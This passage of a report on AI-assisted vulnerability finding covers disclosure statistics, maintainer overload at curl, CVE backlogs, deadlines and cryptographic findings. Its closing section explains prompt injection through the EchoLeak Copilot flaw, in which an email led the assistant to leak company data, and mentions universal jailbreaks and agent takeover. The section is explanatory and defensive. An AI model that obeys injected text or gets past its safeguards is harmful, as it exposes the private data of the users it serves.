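The 94.2% figure doesn't cover the 31,590 candidates that nobody had reviewed. It also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. It therefore measures how often the models described a real bug, but is a poor guide to how many new and useful reports maintainers received.

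Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, 4,147 had not reached maintainers through the reviewed route. Some are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The deadlines start only when Anthropic sends a report, so they don't apply to the bugs still waiting.

The security company VulnCheck judges the same data much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two accounts, explains the difference. VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. VulnCheck also divided by all candidates, most of which no maintainer had seen. The 12%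 is a fairer measure of what happened to the reports. It is still low, but it may rise because many reports were recent.

VulnCheck also points out that the ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to over 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise shows that Anthropic had counted many bugs twice. Anthropic has corrected some of its totals downwards for this reason. VulnCheck instead treats the rise as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. Anthropic separately reports that outsiders are rediscovering flaws more often, but gives no figures.

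For most of the ledger's 7,349 entries, Anthropic has published only a hash of the finding's details, although VulnCheck describes all the entries as public. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash, but the hash can't prove the date beside it, which comes from Anthropic's own records.

The severity of the findings is also uncertain. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. VulnCheck has linked 442 CVE records to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on only two of the flaws. That could mean attackers have little use for most of them, or that maintainers fixed them in time.

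Other programmes report how many flaws have been fixed. Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October, Poireault (2026) reported in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. KIberblick, which runs its own small search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. It checks every finding before sending it, which may explain the better result, but it chose the projects itself and has an interest in the comparison.

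### Whether maintainers can keep up

The best evidence of the burden comes from curl, a tool and library for transferring data that runs in billions of installations. In September 2025 the project received three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2025). Thirteen months later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described several days with about ten new reports each. At that pace, curl would receive about 70 a week, roughly 20 times as many as in September 2025.

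Developers can no longer ignore vulnerability reports produced with AI. Many of the earlier ones described functions and crashes that did not exist, but Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, now calls such reports "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy. Accurate reports take longer to assess than obviously invented ones. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, writes that assessing each report takes hours to days, while the repair is usually quick. If each of ten daily reports took four hours, assessing them would occupy five people full-time, and the curl security team had seven members in 2025.

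Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub and has kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the project made the change because its maintainers were close to their limit and over 90% of recent submissions fell below "high". Open reports let more people help and make duplicates easier to spot, but attackers can also read them.

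When OpenAI reports flaws in other parties' software, it generally follows the maintainer's reporting procedure but avoids public trackers by default. These practices conflict for minor flaws in curl, because curl's procedure sends those reports to a public tracker.

Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. In October, it also introduced OSS Scanner, a faster option that sends participating projects the model's findings without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the service as a response to the shortage of human reviewers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Anthropic exempts these unreviewed findings from its new deadlines.

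The curl project joined and soon received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner rated one as medium and 44 as low, and that many came with a suggested patch. According to VulnCheck, by 9 November the project had made 34 of the reports public. Of these, it had decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed nine. It had therefore confirmed about a quarter of the 25 reports it had assessed. These results show how much checking the faster option leaves to volunteers. They can't disprove the 94.2% on the dashboard, which covers reviewed findings from many projects and doesn't depend on maintainers' judgement.

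### Backlogs in the databases

Confirmed flaws then add to the work of the vulnerability databases. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published in 2026 by 9 November, or about 299 a day. NIST added detail to about 115 records a day in 2025, its best year. It would have to work 2.6 times as fast to analyse every new record, and faster still to reduce its backlog.

Anthropic's findings directly account for little of this growth. VulnCheck attributes 442 records to the company, about 0.5% of the year's total. Researchers elsewhere use similar models, but the CVE count doesn't show how many flaws they found that way.

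Many fixed flaws also never get a CVE record. Anthropic's dashboard lists 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, with some findings counted under both. Anthropic notes there that some maintainers release a fix without publishing either. A provider that updates a component only when a CVE record appears will miss some of these fixes.

A proposed amendment to the US defence budget bill, reported in June 2026, would make CISA legally responsible for the CVE programme, add the analysis of CVE records to the programme's formal mission, and require CISA and NIST to write a joint modernisation plan (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). This would make the programme's future more secure, but somebody would still have to pay for enough analysts or build tools that can do their work.

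### Deadlines, secrecy and money

Anthropic's main argument for shorter deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so a long wait leaves users exposed to attackers who already know about it. The two independent reports of the Starlette flaw support this. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If so, maintainers need to release fixes sooner after writing them. Deadlines also put pressure on suppliers that would otherwise leave a flaw unfixed.

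The argument for longer secrecy is that a fix protects only those who install it. IBM was still replacing an old version of PyTorch in one of its products 11 months after the fix, and many organisations are slower. Anthropic's 30-day wait after a patch helps users who update within a month, but if a maintainer misses the deadline and Anthropic publishes the flaw anyway, users have no patch to install. Short deadlines may also lead overworked maintainers to release poorly tested patches.

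Anthropic at first required Project Glasswing participants to keep their findings confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the company relaxed this rule after critics argued that the secrecy put smaller organisations at risk. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing.

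More money for maintainers would ease the conflict between the two positions, because a project with paid staff could meet a short deadline. Anthropic includes suggested patches where it can and offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription. These help most with writing code, but curl is short of experienced people who can judge whether a bug matters. A project needs money to pay such people for longer than six months.

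A reasonable compromise would tie the disclosure deadline to how much help comes with a report. Thirty days is defensible for a serious flaw if a human has confirmed it and the finder supplies a tested patch, but much harder to defend for the eighth report of a moderate flaw that a volunteer receives in a week. Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace for its reports addresses that case only if other finders do the same, because curl's maintainers have to deal with everyone's reports at once.

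### Cryptography: HAWK and the December statement

The policies are written for flaws that a maintainer can patch. Two cryptographic discoveries in 2026 did not fit this pattern, and Anthropic disclosed them in opposite ways.

HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and a candidate in NIST's search for new standards. Its developers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced on 28 July that researchers using Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK.

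Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and later announced it on NIST's public mailing list when it published the results. The designers helped to verify the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). By 3 August they had withdrawn the scheme. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) regards the withdrawal as good news because the evaluation process exposed the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme. Full publication was easy to justify, since no production system used HAWK and nobody had to install a patch.

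On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to move faster to NIST's post-quantum standards, which the findings do not affect.

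This restraint is reasonable because no single maintainer can repair a mathematical weakness, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Both outbound policies also allow it. Anthropic can depart from its deadlines for a compelling security reason, and OpenAI can share findings with public bodies instead of publishing them.

Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Naming the standards might have calmed some of these fears, but it would also have shown attackers which standards to target.

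A provider can't check its components for a weakness nobody has named, but it can list where its products use cryptography, ask suppliers when they will switch to the post-quantum standards, and prioritize data that must stay secret for many years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

### Flaws in the models themselves

AI-specific vulnerabilities fit poorly into the disclosure system for similar reasons. EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the few with a CVE identifier, CVE-2025-32711. The security firm Aim Labs found it, and Microsoft published the CVE record in June 2025. The flaw allowed *prompt injection*, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. An email could make Copilot disclose a company's internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed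 the flaw on its own servers and knew of no customers who had been attacked.

Coordinated disclosure worked here because one company controlled the product and could change it for everyone. The CVE record gave customers an identifier for the flaw, but they had no version number to check or update to install. Under OpenAI's general rule on server flaws, a similar problem in ChatGPT would probably not have received an identifier.

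The repair also covered only Copilot. Language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they read, so other assistants that read email and have access to private data can have the same weakness. A developer can add filters, retrain the model or limit what it may do, but these measures usually make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out, so it is hard to say when such a flaw is fixed. The developer of an open-weight model also can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

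Many of these problems fall outside ordinary inbound policies. OpenAI has opened a separate safety bug bounty for risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities, including text that can "reliably" take over a user's AI agent. Reliability matters because a model may resist an attack once and fail the next time, so a programme has to decide how often an attack must work. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that consistently get past a model's safeguards. The form covers only jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats.

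Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended:

- standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, with rules of conduct for the researchers who send them
- disclosure programmes at AI developers that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action
- a shared way to pass a report to every developer whose model may have the same flaw

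OpenAI's bounty and Anthropic's form partly meet the second recommendation, though there is no evidence that the proposal led to either. Both are narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted, and each company decides which reports it accepts.

Developers have made less progress on sharing reports. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had earlier argued that model developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to exchange such information. This helps the largest developers, but a small company that adapts an open-weight model isn't part of the exchange and may never hear about a flaw its model shares with theirs.

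The small firm that sells the insurers' assistant therefore can't rely on a database entry or an advisory to learn that its model is vulnerable to a new form of prompt injection. The firm has to do its own testing and keep the model's permissions narrow to limit the damage from an attack.
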